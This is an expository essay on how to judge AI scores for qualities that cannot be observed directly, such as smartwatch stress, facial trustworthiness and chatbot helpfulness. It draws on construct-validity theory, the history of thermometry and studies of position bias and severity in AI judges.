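# Overseeing AI Scores for Qualities That Cannot Be Checked Directly

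## Scores that nothing can check directly

Many AI systems score qualities that nobody can observe directly. A smartwatch rates its wearer's stress, and other programs rate the trustworthiness of a face, the risk that a defendant will offend again, or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. People use these scores to decide whether to cancel a run, turn down a tenant or keep someone in jail, and to train other AI models to produce answers that score higher. A stress score can't be checked against a more accurate instrument, as a kitchen scale's reading can, so whoever has to approve or supervise it needs other grounds for trusting it. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence, anxiety and personality, and they developed most of the methods for dealing with it.

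Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* describes a stress score from 0 to 100, which the watch calculates from heart rate variability (the small changes in the time between heartbeats) while the wearer is inactive. Garmin counts scores up to 25 as rest and scores above 75 as high stress. According to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*, a proprietary algorithm in the Vivosmart 4 model produces a score every three minutes and pauses when the wearer moves about. The score would be wrong if it were 85 while the wearer was calm, or 15 while the wearer was badly worried. A medical heart monitor could show that the watch had misread the heartbeat, but not whether the heartbeat meant stress, because the heart also speeds up with excitement or sexual arousal, as the psychologist Eiko Fried points out in Leiden University's *Does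 your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025). One could ask the wearer instead, but the review *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* found that few studies gave robust evidence for the smartphone questions they used, and that researchers had adapted many of those questions from questionnaires that were not designed to measure stress in the moment.

A rating of someone's trustworthiness from their face is even harder to check. It would seem wrong if a person with a high score went on to cheat people. A second panel of viewers could not show that the rating was wrong, because they would only add their own impressions of the face. Records of behaviour are better evidence, but repaying a loan also depends on having the money, and a person may be honest with money but careless with secrets.

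One defendant's outcome cannot show that a risk score of 30 per cent was wrong, whether or not the defendant reoffends. Checking the score requires a large group of people who received it. If 60 in every 100 of them reoffend, the score was too low. Counting reoffenders means relying on police records, which miss unreported offences and include arrests of innocent people.

A helpfulness score of nine out of ten seems wrong if the answer left the user worse off, but the user may not know that it did. For example, a confident answer that gives a false dosage can still please the user. Even two experts who both notice the error may disagree about whether a short or a full answer would have been more helpful.

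Psychologists have terms for these problems. A *construct* is a quality, such as stress, that people don't observe directly but infer from observations, such as a frown, a racing pulse or a tick on a questionnaire. An *instrument* is any procedure that yields a score, such as a wrist sensor or a language model that grades essays. A *criterion* is an outcome or measure that people accept as the standard for testing a score. For a test meant to pick out future pilots, the criterion could be passing flight training. *Reliability* is the degree to which an instrument gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. A bathroom scale that shows 73 kilograms three times in a minute is reliable. *Validity* is the degree to which a score means what people say it means, though theorists disagree about how to define it more exactly. If the person on the scale weighs 70 kilograms, the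 reading is reliable but not valid as a statement of weight.

### Three situations

The claim that nothing can check a score covers several different situations. In the mildest, a criterion exists but is expensive or slow to arrive. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give an example from career counselling in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The Strong Vocational Interest Blank compares a student's interests with those of people who are happy in various occupations. Students' careers 19 years later provided a respectable check on the scores, since most of those with high engineering scores in college were in engineering careers.

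In other cases there is only a flawed *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, such as re-arrest for reoffending. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who wants to know whether counting the dots on a figure in the Bender-Gestalt test, a drawing test, indicates "compulsive rigidity", and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient did not count the dots, yet the psychiatrist rated him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good or as poor a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so only habit makes the psychiatrist's rating the standard for judging the dot-counting.

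The third predicament is disagreement about what the word means. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on other people, and another includes hostility that a person represses. Cronbach and Meehl observe that evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. More data cannot settle the dispute, because both psychologists accept the data.

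The same score can fall under any of these headings, depending on what its makers or users claim for it.

| Score | Claim with a usable criterion | Claim with only a proxy | Claim whose meaning people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch's stress number | Heart rate variability at rest is low | The wearer feels stressed | The wearer is under too much stress |
| Face rating | Most viewers will call this face trustworthy | This person will keep a promise | This person is trustworthy |
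| Risk score | Police will arrest this person again within two years | This person will commit another offence | This person is dangerous |
| Helpfulness score | This user will press the approval button | The answer will help the user solve the problem | The answer is helpful |

The score is calculated the same way across a row. A developer who tests a risk score against re-arrest and then markets it as a measure of dangerousness has evidence only for the claim about re-arrest. Cronbach and Meehl put the general point this way: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A developer can also move in the other direction. A company that cannot defend the claim that its watch detects stress may be able to defend the claim that it detects a change in heart rhythm, and a buyer can then decide whether that is worth knowing about.

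### Cronbach and Meehl's proposal

Cronbach and Meehl both served on a committee of the American Psychological Association that set out, between 1950 and 1954, what researchers should investigate before a test is published. Researchers already knew two ways to check a test. They could correlate its scores with a criterion measured at the same time or later, or they could define a body of material, such as the words in a spelling syllabus, and show that the test sampled it fairly. Both work well where they apply. For example, an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks cares only about their performance on the job, can measure it, and needs no theory of what the test reveals.

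Both checks require people to accept something as defining the quality, and for anxiety or rigidity they accept no such thing. An investigator who doubts the criterion has to test it against a better one, and then has to test that one, a regress for which Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration". They proposed *construct validation*, which means gathering several kinds of evidence for what a score means when no criterion is fully adequate. The investigator states what the construct is supposed to be, works out what ought to happen if the test measures it, and then checks whether that happens. The psychiatrist's rating can still count as evidence, but the investigator has to examine it along with everything else.

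Their worked example is an imaginary test called X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) If the only claim is that X predicts this sweating, the correlation and a description of the study are all the evidence it needs. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more, because X might instead measure academic aspiration, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. An experimenter could test this by threatening students with losing money instead. If X measures aspiration, the results should change.

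Cronbach and Meehl then add further findings. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking, and 0.68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing measure. Average scores on X are highest in patients with an anxiety state, followed by patients with reactive depression, people without a diagnosis, and people with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality. Sweating at the threat of failing psychology correlates 0.60 with the response to the threat of failing mathematics, so the reaction is not specific to one subject. X has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation, all of which should correlate with academic aspiration. Cronbach and Meehl think it "fairly safe" at this point to drop the aspiration interpretation.

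The null results provide much of the evidence here, but only because someone said in advance what aspiration would predict. They don't test any rival explanation that nobody thought of. General unhappiness, for instance, would plausibly make students look tense, raise their scores on an anxiety scale, and make depressed patients score higher than people without a diagnosis. To separate anxiety from unhappiness, the investigator would need further predictions on which the two differ.

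Cronbach and Meehl call the whole set of expected relations a *nomological network*. It consists of the laws, strict or statistical, that tie a construct to things people can observe and to other constructs. On their view, the network gives the construct its meaning, so a vague network leaves the construct vague. At least some of these laws must involve observations, and the steps of inference must be public. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be mistaken, or the study may have been a poor one. An investigator may revise the theory and keep the test, but must then collect fresh data to test the revision. Without that rule, a test's supporters could explain away every failure. Cronbach and Meehl allow less latitude to people who only want to use the test, and see no justification for basing final decisions on it until the evidence is in.

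This work estimates the degree to which a test measures a quality. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. Creativity therefore seems to account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the test's reliable variation. The lower figure is less certain because the test and the laboratory problem might share something other than creativity.

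Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, trace some of the unwarranted claims in the social sciences to construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl popularised it. They imagine a survey that asks only how many Beach Boys records a person has bought. The answers would correlate with age, and so would predict arthritis and heart disease, yet nobody would say that the survey measures health. A strong correlation between two instruments also doesn't show that they measure the same thing. The weight of a stack of identical blocks is proportional to its height, but a balance measures weight and a ruler measures length. This is a fair criticism of researchers who stop after finding a few positive correlations. It has less force against the anxiety example, where the investigator has to name rival explanations and look for results that would favour them. In the Beach Boys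 case, comparing people of the same age would remove most of the survey's power to predict arthritis.

### The coordination problem

Scores that cannot be checked directly raise a problem that also troubled physicists. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) explains that testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, but knowing that the method is reliable already requires a theory of mass. Philosophers call this the *problem of coordination*, and *The experimental psychology behind coordination* (Padovani, 2026) treats construct validity as its close analogue in psychology.

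The philosopher Hasok Chang worked the problem out for temperature in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, give the argument in four steps. We want to measure a quantity X. We cannot observe X, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y. The inference needs a rule, X = f(Y). But we cannot find or test the rule by experiment, because we would already need to know the values of X. For a thermometer, X is temperature and Y is the height of the liquid. For the watch, X is stress, Y is heart rate variability, and f is the proprietary algorithm.

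Thermometers marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point still gave different readings in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid was right by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperature. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which could not be tested without a trustworthy thermometer. John Dalton objected that the mixtures proved little until someone had settled that point.

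Yet people did end up with trustworthy thermometers. Cronbach and Meehl use this history to show how an instrument can become a better measure than the standard first used to check it. People first judged temperature by touch, and it wasn't obvious that a column of mercury measured the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl give four reasons people came to accept the mercury reading. The column rose and fell with how hot things felt. Different observers agreed on the reading. The mercury also revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as melting points that hardly vary between samples of the same material. Finally, kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles too small to see, explained why mercury expands.

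After that, people could use the thermometer to correct their sense of touch. In the classic demonstration, described in the NYU notes, someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same bowl of lukewarm water. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer shows one temperature throughout. Chang calls the long process *epistemic iteration*. Each generation starts from the standards it inherits, respects them as far as is plausible, and uses them to build something that can correct them.

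Stable reference points for thermometers took a lot of work to establish. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of its water, and then found that the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. The boiling point became dependable only once people had specified the pressure, the vessel and the placement of the thermometer. When the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers in the 1840s, he stopped trying to determine which kind was true and instead tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different sorts of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This gave Regnault a good reason to stop trusting mercury at those temperatures,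 though it did not prove the air thermometer right.

### What a stress score and a helpfulness score have in common with a thermometer

One study casts doubt on the claim that a smartwatch's stress score tracks felt stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, gave 781 students a Garmin watch for three months and sent them four short surveys a day. The watch's sleep measures were robustly associated with what the students reported, and its tiredness measures were more weakly associated. For stress, the watch and the students' reports did not overlap in most individuals. The study was exploratory, and they acknowledge that the two measures may be of different things that share a name. Still, people had reason to take early thermometers seriously because the mercury rose when things felt hotter, and the stress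 score lacked that kind of agreement for most of these students.

The watch does better on the other conditions if it is claimed to measure only bodily arousal. Siepe and colleagues cite earlier work in which wearable devices captured much of what laboratory equipment records about arousal, with some limitations. Physiology also offers a partial theory, which links heart rate variability to the balance between the branches of the nervous system that rouse and calm the body, but this theory can't be used to distinguish fear from delight. The research base for new regularities is thinner than the number of papers suggests. Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students. Of these, 84 relied on existing datasets, and about 80 per cent of those 84 used the same one, which contains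 data from 15 people.

A helpfulness score has one advantage over the watch, because developers commonly fit such scores to human judgements of answers, which builds in some agreement with those judgements. Scoring the same text again may also give much the same number. But helpfulness lacks other checks that are available for temperature. Melting ice provides a fixed point for thermometers, whereas no answer is equally helpful to every reader. The same explanation of a tax rule can help an accountant and baffle a pensioner. No theory of helpfulness yields surprising predictions that anyone could check. And when a score and a human rater disagree, there is no demonstration like the bowl of lukewarm water to show which of them is wrong.

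Psychology has had some success with the approach that worked for the thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, which people first trusted because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, psychologists would trust an IQ score of 135 over the complaints of three teachers, and would look for whatever had held the child back or misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl name no theory that supports the test as kinetic theory supports the thermometer, so trusting the test over the teachers looks less secure than trusting the thermometer.

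Researchers disagree about whether this route is open to every construct. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* argues that most natural sciences can build on shared perception, as when people look at a column of mercury together and agree on what they see, but that psychology has trouble doing so. Progress can also stall when researchers neglect the concept itself. In *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, Jiménez-Buedo (2026) examines two experiments in which people divide money with a stranger, and which researchers often describe as measures of altruism or generosity. Jiménez-Buedo accepts that some circularity is normal when a measure is new, but finds that researchers seldom say what generosity is and use the experiments for many unrelated purposes, so no common concept gets sharper. A developer who defines helpfulness as whatever the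 raters preferred neglects the concept in the same way and stops the iteration at its first step.

Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires can develop as measures of physical quantities did, because ethical judgements about what makes a life go well affect what a questionnaire ought to measure, and those judgements vary with the setting. Some concepts may also be too varied for a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives poverty and the quality of PhD programmes as examples, and reports the view of the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that such concepts need a table of indicators, or different measures for different purposes. Helpfulness looks like another such concept. Separate scores for whether an answer is correct, addresses the question and is clear to the particular reader would each be easier to test than one score for all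 three.

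## Stating what the score is claimed to measure

Before approving a score, an overseer should write down everything that would have to be true for the score to justify the decision people will base on it. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, built a method of validation around this task. The overseer specifies the claims involved in a particular interpretation and use of the score, then evaluates them. Kane distinguishes four kinds of inference. *Scoring* goes from what the instrument recorded to a number. *Generalisation* goes from that number to the number expected on other occasions. *Extrapolation* goes from that expected number to the quality outside the test, and a *decision rule* goes from the quality to an action.

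### From a pulse to a shift

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses watches and plans to send home anyone with a high stress score. The plan depends on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor recorded the pulse correctly | A medical heart monitor worn at the same time, on the ward | A loose strap distorts the signal |
| The pulse shows that the body was aroused for psychological reasons | Readings from the same people at rest and during stressful tasks | The nurse has a fever or has just drunk coffee |
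| The nurse felt strained | The nurse's own reports from the same minutes | The nurse was excited about good news |
| The strain has lasted | Scores and reports over several weeks | It was one bad night |
| The nurse is unfit for the shift | Records of how nurses with lasting strain perform at work | Many strained nurses work safely |

Laboratory studies mostly bear on the second claim. Sathyanarayana and colleagues list tasks that researchers use to induce stress, such as mental arithmetic, public speaking and the cold pressor test, in which people hold a hand in very cold water. Researchers compare the signals recorded during these tasks with those recorded at rest. But cold water can cause bodily arousal without worry. Outside the laboratory, researchers instead compare the signals with people's own reports, which bears on the third claim. So two companies can both advertise a stress detector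 when one has evidence only about arousal and the other has evidence about feelings.

Siepe and colleagues' study of students puts the third claim in doubt, because the watch's readings did not overlap with reported stress for most students. Ten more comparisons with a heart monitor would not help, because they would only strengthen the first claim.

Generalisation is a problem too. The watch in the earlier study of nurses pauses scoring when the wearer moves about. Nurses walk a lot, so many of their readings may come from breaks and paperwork. Even if every reading was correct, the average could be a poor guide to the rest of the shift.

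Errors can add up along the chain. Suppose 100 nurses have high scores and 90 of them are actually aroused. Of those 90, 50 feel strained, 20 of the 50 have felt strained for weeks, and five of the 20 are unfit to work. Each step looks like a reasonable guess, but if the hospital sends all 100 home, it has good grounds in only five cases. A few of the other 95 may be unfit for other reasons, but the watch would have caught them only by luck.

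The decision also needs evidence. Sending a strained nurse home might help the nurse but leave the ward dangerously short of staff. Similarly, a school that holds back children with low scores on a readiness test is relying on the claim that they would do better if they waited a year. Evidence that low-scoring children struggle in their first year does not show this.

### From an everyday word to a rubric

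Two managers can agree that a nurse is strained and mean different things by it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) sets out a four-level framework for settling what a term means before measuring it, much like an earlier scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by the term. The *systematized concept* is the definition that the developers settle on and write down. The *instruments* are the questions, prompts or programs that apply this definition, and the *measurements* are the individual results. Wallach and colleagues observe that people in machine learning appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instruments.

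An example comes from *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper about inconsistent scores from AI judges, which are language models that people prompt to rate or compare outputs. One of its prompts asks the model to rate an answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 but doesn't define helpfulness. It lists factors to consider, including the answer's relevance to the user, depth of insight, clarity of guidance, "practical utility" and "effectiveness". The last two are nearly synonyms for helpfulness, so the developer has largely left the definition to the model.

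The list also leaves out whether the answer is true. An answer that gives a false dosage could be relevant, clear and apparently practical. Psychologists call this fault *construct underrepresentation*: the indicators miss part of the construct. The opposite fault is *construct-irrelevant variance*, where something outside the construct affects the score. Asking for depth of insight might introduce it by favouring long answers, although a patient who asks how many tablets to take may need only a number. In the prompt's partial defence, *TrustJudge* separately instructs the judge to assess factual accuracy, and to disregard length when doing so. This omission of accuracy matters when someone reports the helpfulness score alone.

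A developer could instead start from a definition. For example, an answer might count as helpful to the extent that it enables the user to correctly do what they were trying to do. Errors then make an answer less helpful, and it gets no credit for length. The developer can also use the definition to decide what to check, such as whether the instructions are correct, whether they fit the circumstances the user mentioned, and whether someone with the user's knowledge could carry them out.

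One could object that people also ask questions out of curiosity or for comfort, which this definition ignores, so it may suit a tax helpline but not a general chatbot. It is much better to hear that objection before collecting 50,000 ratings than afterwards. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that their framework lets people with different perspectives join debates about the concept. Nurses, for instance, don't need to know how a watch measures stress to object to a definition that includes a busy shift they enjoyed.

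### Trustworthiness in old portraits

Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, wanted to know whether Europeans came to trust each other more over the past five centuries. They could not survey people from earlier centuries, so they scored how trustworthy the faces in portraits looked. They used the program OpenFace to detect facial muscle contractions, such as those in a smile. They then trained a model on computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had designed to look more or less trustworthy. They applied it to 1,962 portraits from the National Portrait Gallery in London, dated 1505 to 2016, and to 4,106 portraits from 19 Western European countries. Scores rose over time in both collections, and GDP per person explained the rise better than the date alone.

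Drawing a conclusion about trust from these scores requires three claims. The first is that the score predicts how trustworthy a viewer today would find the face. The second is that higher scores in a period mean that people in that period cared more about looking trustworthy. The third is that people trust each other more in societies where sitters care about looking trustworthy.

The evidence for the first claim is weaker for real faces than for computer-generated ones. The model's scores correlated 0.85 with the intended trustworthiness of computer-generated faces it had not seen before, but only 0.22 with human ratings of 768 photographs of real people, which means the scores and ratings shared about 5 per cent of their variation. Safra and colleagues also checked that the model gave higher scores to women, younger people and smiling faces, as human raters do. This is good evidence that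 the model imitates human impressions, including prejudices, but it is a source of error for the third claim. If a gallery's later portraits included more young women, its scores would rise over time for reasons unrelated to trust, and Safra and colleagues had to adjust the English results for sex and age.

To test the third claim, they scored 2,277 selfies from six cities and found higher scores where surveys reported more trust and cooperation. But the surveys give only one trust figure per country, so the test compares only six places, which also differ in many other ways, including how people pose for photographs.

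In their published comment *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, Spanton and Guest (2022) object that the study conflates perceived trustworthiness, an observer's impression of a face, with trusting behaviour. People can smile in discomfort or to deceive. The original abstract also said that the rise in trustworthiness paralleled a decline in violence between people and a rise in democratic values. Spanton and Guest point out that the study contained no primary analysis of violence. The link with democracy was absent in one collection and disappeared in the other once the analysis included the date.

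They also compare the model to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from the body and especially the face. The Donders Institute's *Mixing psychology and AI takes careful thought* explains how a project about facial expressions could become physiognomy. Impressions of trustworthiness depend partly on things people control, such as smiling, and partly on things they don't, such as the width of the nose or the resting position of the mouth. If a model imitates the whole impression, its score includes features people didn't choose. The comparison is strongest against using the score to judge a person's character. It is weaker against a claim about how viewers react to faces on average, though Spanton and Guest reply that even such a model turns a human bias into a system that others could use to make decisions about people.

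Safra, Chevallier and colleagues respond to readers' criticisms in *Author Correction* (2022). They accept that they had used "trustworthiness" inaccurately and replace it with "perceived trustworthiness" throughout, including in the title. They state that the algorithm does not quantify anyone's actual trustworthiness and was never intended to. They also remove the sentence about violence and democracy from the abstract. They partly attribute the low correlation with human ratings to the computer-generated faces, which had no hair or skin texture. But the corrected article still calls the score a proxy for social trust and concludes that the results suggest an actual shift in social trust. The correction therefore clarifies what the score is but adds no support for inferring social trust from faces.

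In a later paper, *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, Guillou, Safra and Baumard (2023) defend the narrower claim that the scores are mainly evidence of how important it was to appear trustworthy. They acknowledge that a sitter could look trustworthy without being so. They also tested whether the original results held in two new collections. Scores rose over time in 966 portraits of European sovereigns, which makes it less likely that the original rise came only from a growing share of middle-class sitters. Scores did not rise in 764 portraits from the Palace of Versailles. The researchers calculated that samples of more than 750 should nearly always show an effect like the original one, although Versailles had few portraits from before 1600 or after 1850. GDP did not predict the scores in either collection once the analysis included the date.

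Guillou and colleagues also give a good example of construct underrepresentation. Painters used dogs as symbols of loyalty and conveyed messages through costume and pose, but the model scores only the face. If painters once showed that a man was dependable by putting a dog at his feet, and later by making him smile, the scores would rise even if sitters had always cared about looking trustworthy.

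### Two theories of validity

The critics of the portrait study asked whether the evidence supported the interpretation, but some theorists define validity differently. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, a stress watch is valid if strain exists and differences in strain produce differences in the score, even if no one has evidence of this yet.

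The psychologist Samuel Messick saw validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Kane's method likewise evaluates interpretations and uses. American professional standards for testing define validity in similar terms, and Shepard (2016) defends that definition in *Evaluating test validity* because it combines interpretation and use in a single idea.

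Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, attacks this approach with an imaginary "number test", which asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. The proposed interpretation is that the answers measure no psychological attribute. In the example, studies support this interpretation because the answers do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. The interpretation is therefore valid, even though the test plainly is not. A defender could reply that Messick and Kane meant only interpretations that someone would want to make. Borsboom answers that we basically want only one kind, that the test measures a certain attribute, and that we need only ask whether such an interpretation is true.

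I think a more ordinary case is more troubling than the number test. A hospital might have good evidence that its watches measure strain, then find out that they were mostly responding to coffee. If validity is a judgement about the evidence, the interpretation was valid last year and is invalid now, although the watches work as before. Borsboom can say more naturally that the evidence was misleading. He compares validity to truth, and *validation*, the work of finding out whether a test is valid, to testing a theory. But nobody can inspect the truth directly. An overseer has only the evidence when making a decision, and Kane's method at least gives a way to organise it.

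Borsboom also rejects Cronbach and Meehl's idea that a network of relations can give a construct its meaning. If the network describes intelligence as whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, too many other things fit the description, perhaps including years of schooling. Physics has theories precise enough to pick out a single quantity, but psychology rarely does. Borsboom therefore treats a match between predicted and observed relations as useful evidence that a test is valid, but not as validity itself.

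There is a separate objection to treating meaning and use as one idea. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for a particular use of it. A watch might measure strain well, and it could still be wrong for a hospital to choose whom to dismiss on that basis. (Whether harmful consequences make a score less valid is a further dispute.)

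Borsboom explains that measuring a quality and predicting an outcome can require different tests. To measure strain, a developer wants questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, since strain affects all of them. To predict sick leave, the developer wants each question to add new information, so the questionnaire might ask about strain, the ages of the nurse's children and the length of the journey to work. This second questionnaire may well predict absences better, but its total does not measure any one thing. An overseer should therefore not accept a score's success at predicting sick leave as proof that it measures strain.

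The causal theory also has serious problems. The worst for anyone who has to make a decision is that very poor instruments can count as valid. Borsboom holds that validity is not a matter of degree, and that a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it produce variations in the results. If strain caused 1 per cent of the variation in a watch's scores and coffee caused most of the rest, the watch would count as valid for measuring strain. Borsboom does describe the ideal test as a gateway that conveys the intended attribute and blocks many others, but the two-part definition doesn't require any blocking. Borsboom leaves the question of how well a test measures to the technical literature on testing, but the hospital needs to know both whether the watch measures strain and how well.

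The requirement that the attribute exist is also hard to meet. Borsboom admits that an attribute's existence is difficult to prove or refute, and accepts that some familiar scores fail the requirement. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines salary, education and neighbourhood, so a high salary is part of a person's status rather than a result of it. Borsboom concludes that researchers construct this status rather than measure it, so the choice of components is a matter of convention and usefulness. A helpfulness score that adds up marks for relevance, clarity and correctness seems similar. On the causal theory, one can ask whether the clarity mark is valid, but not whether the total is. That seems right to me, but a company that trains a chatbot to raise the total still has to defend its choice of components and weights.

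An overseer's task differs under the two theories. Someone who follows Messick and Kane asks for a written statement of the score's intended interpretation and use, with evidence for every claim that links the score to them, and asks again whenever the use changes. If the hospital bought the watches to help nurses look after themselves and later starts to plan shifts with them, the old evidence is no longer enough. Under the causal theory, the new use does not affect the watches' validity, so the overseer would have to object to it on other grounds.

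Someone who follows Borsboom asks the developer to explain how differences in the quality cause differences in the score. An experiment can test that explanation, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies the idea to AI judges by altering texts and checking how the judges respond. The overseer should also ask whether the developer means differences between people or changes within one person. Borsboom defends the causal claim for intelligence only for differences between people, and does not say that one person's intelligence causes that person's score. For the watch, a study showing that strained nurses have higher scores than relaxed ones would not show that a particular nurse's score rises when that nurse becomes more strained. A hospital that compares each nurse's score with their usual level needs evidence that it does.

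## Testing whether the score is consistent

Under either theory of validity, a score should stay the same when nothing relevant to the quality has changed. An overseer can test this without knowing the right answers by rescoring the same material with one thing changed at a time. Suppose a company uses an AI judge to decide which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. The company can run five checks.

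### Five checks

The company starts by sending the judge exactly the same input again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a different verdict on the second run mostly reflects that randomness. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness. Setting it to 0 removes most of the randomness but can hide how close the decision was. Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the model then always gives its most probable word, even if another was almost as probable. The company also has to switch off caching, or it may get back a stored copy of the first verdict.

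Next, the company swaps the order of the two answers to test for *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, when they repeated the same input. But swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19 per cent of pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, swapping changed 37 per cent of its verdicts.

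Order matters more when the answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7 per cent of pairs. When all six came from one model, it was inconsistent on 25 per cent. Developers who use a judge to train a model often need it to choose between answers from the same model.

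Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students on 50 of the questions and found inconsistent verdicts on 14.5 per cent of the easier pairs and 33.2 per cent of the harder ones. The two orders of each pair went to different students, so these figures include disagreement between people, while Gemini was compared only with itself. They therefore don't show that the students were less consistent than Gemini. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a pair can have more than one defensible verdict. Still, the result counts against treating a single person's verdict as the correct one.

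The third check is to reword the judge's instructions without changing their meaning. It is easy to change the meaning by accident. Messing gave models a multiple-choice exam with four versions of the instructions, and accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent. A fifth version left out the request to answer with a letter, and the system cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have made the models look extremely sensitive to wording, when that version had in fact changed the task.

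The company can then give the same answers and instructions to another judge, to find out how much the scores depend on the choice of model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares three judges on several measures. On one measure, their agreement was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judges agreed no better on how to rank the answers, so a difference in strictness alone does not explain the disagreement.

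Finally, the company repeats the test whenever the judge's model changes. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the model, prompt template, rubric, text-generation settings, the program that reads the verdict and the system that runs it all. Changing any one of these creates a new judge. A provider can change some of them without telling its customers, so the company should also repeat the test on a schedule.

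### Severity, halo and new versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay scoring, shows how much the choice of judge and version can affect scores. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve AI judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays.

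The judges differed most in *severity*, the tendency to give low scores. On the same essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference doesn't affect correlation, so a judge could take 200 points off every essay and still have the same correlation. Two trained people had scored each English essay, and their averages differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale, whereas the AI judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it.

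Severity matters most where there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, and taking the human scores as correct, the judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the judge's average offset and removed it. This cut wrongful failures to 10 per cent of all essays, but another 16 per cent now wrongly passed. A judge that misclassifies about a quarter of the essays should not decide alone who passes.

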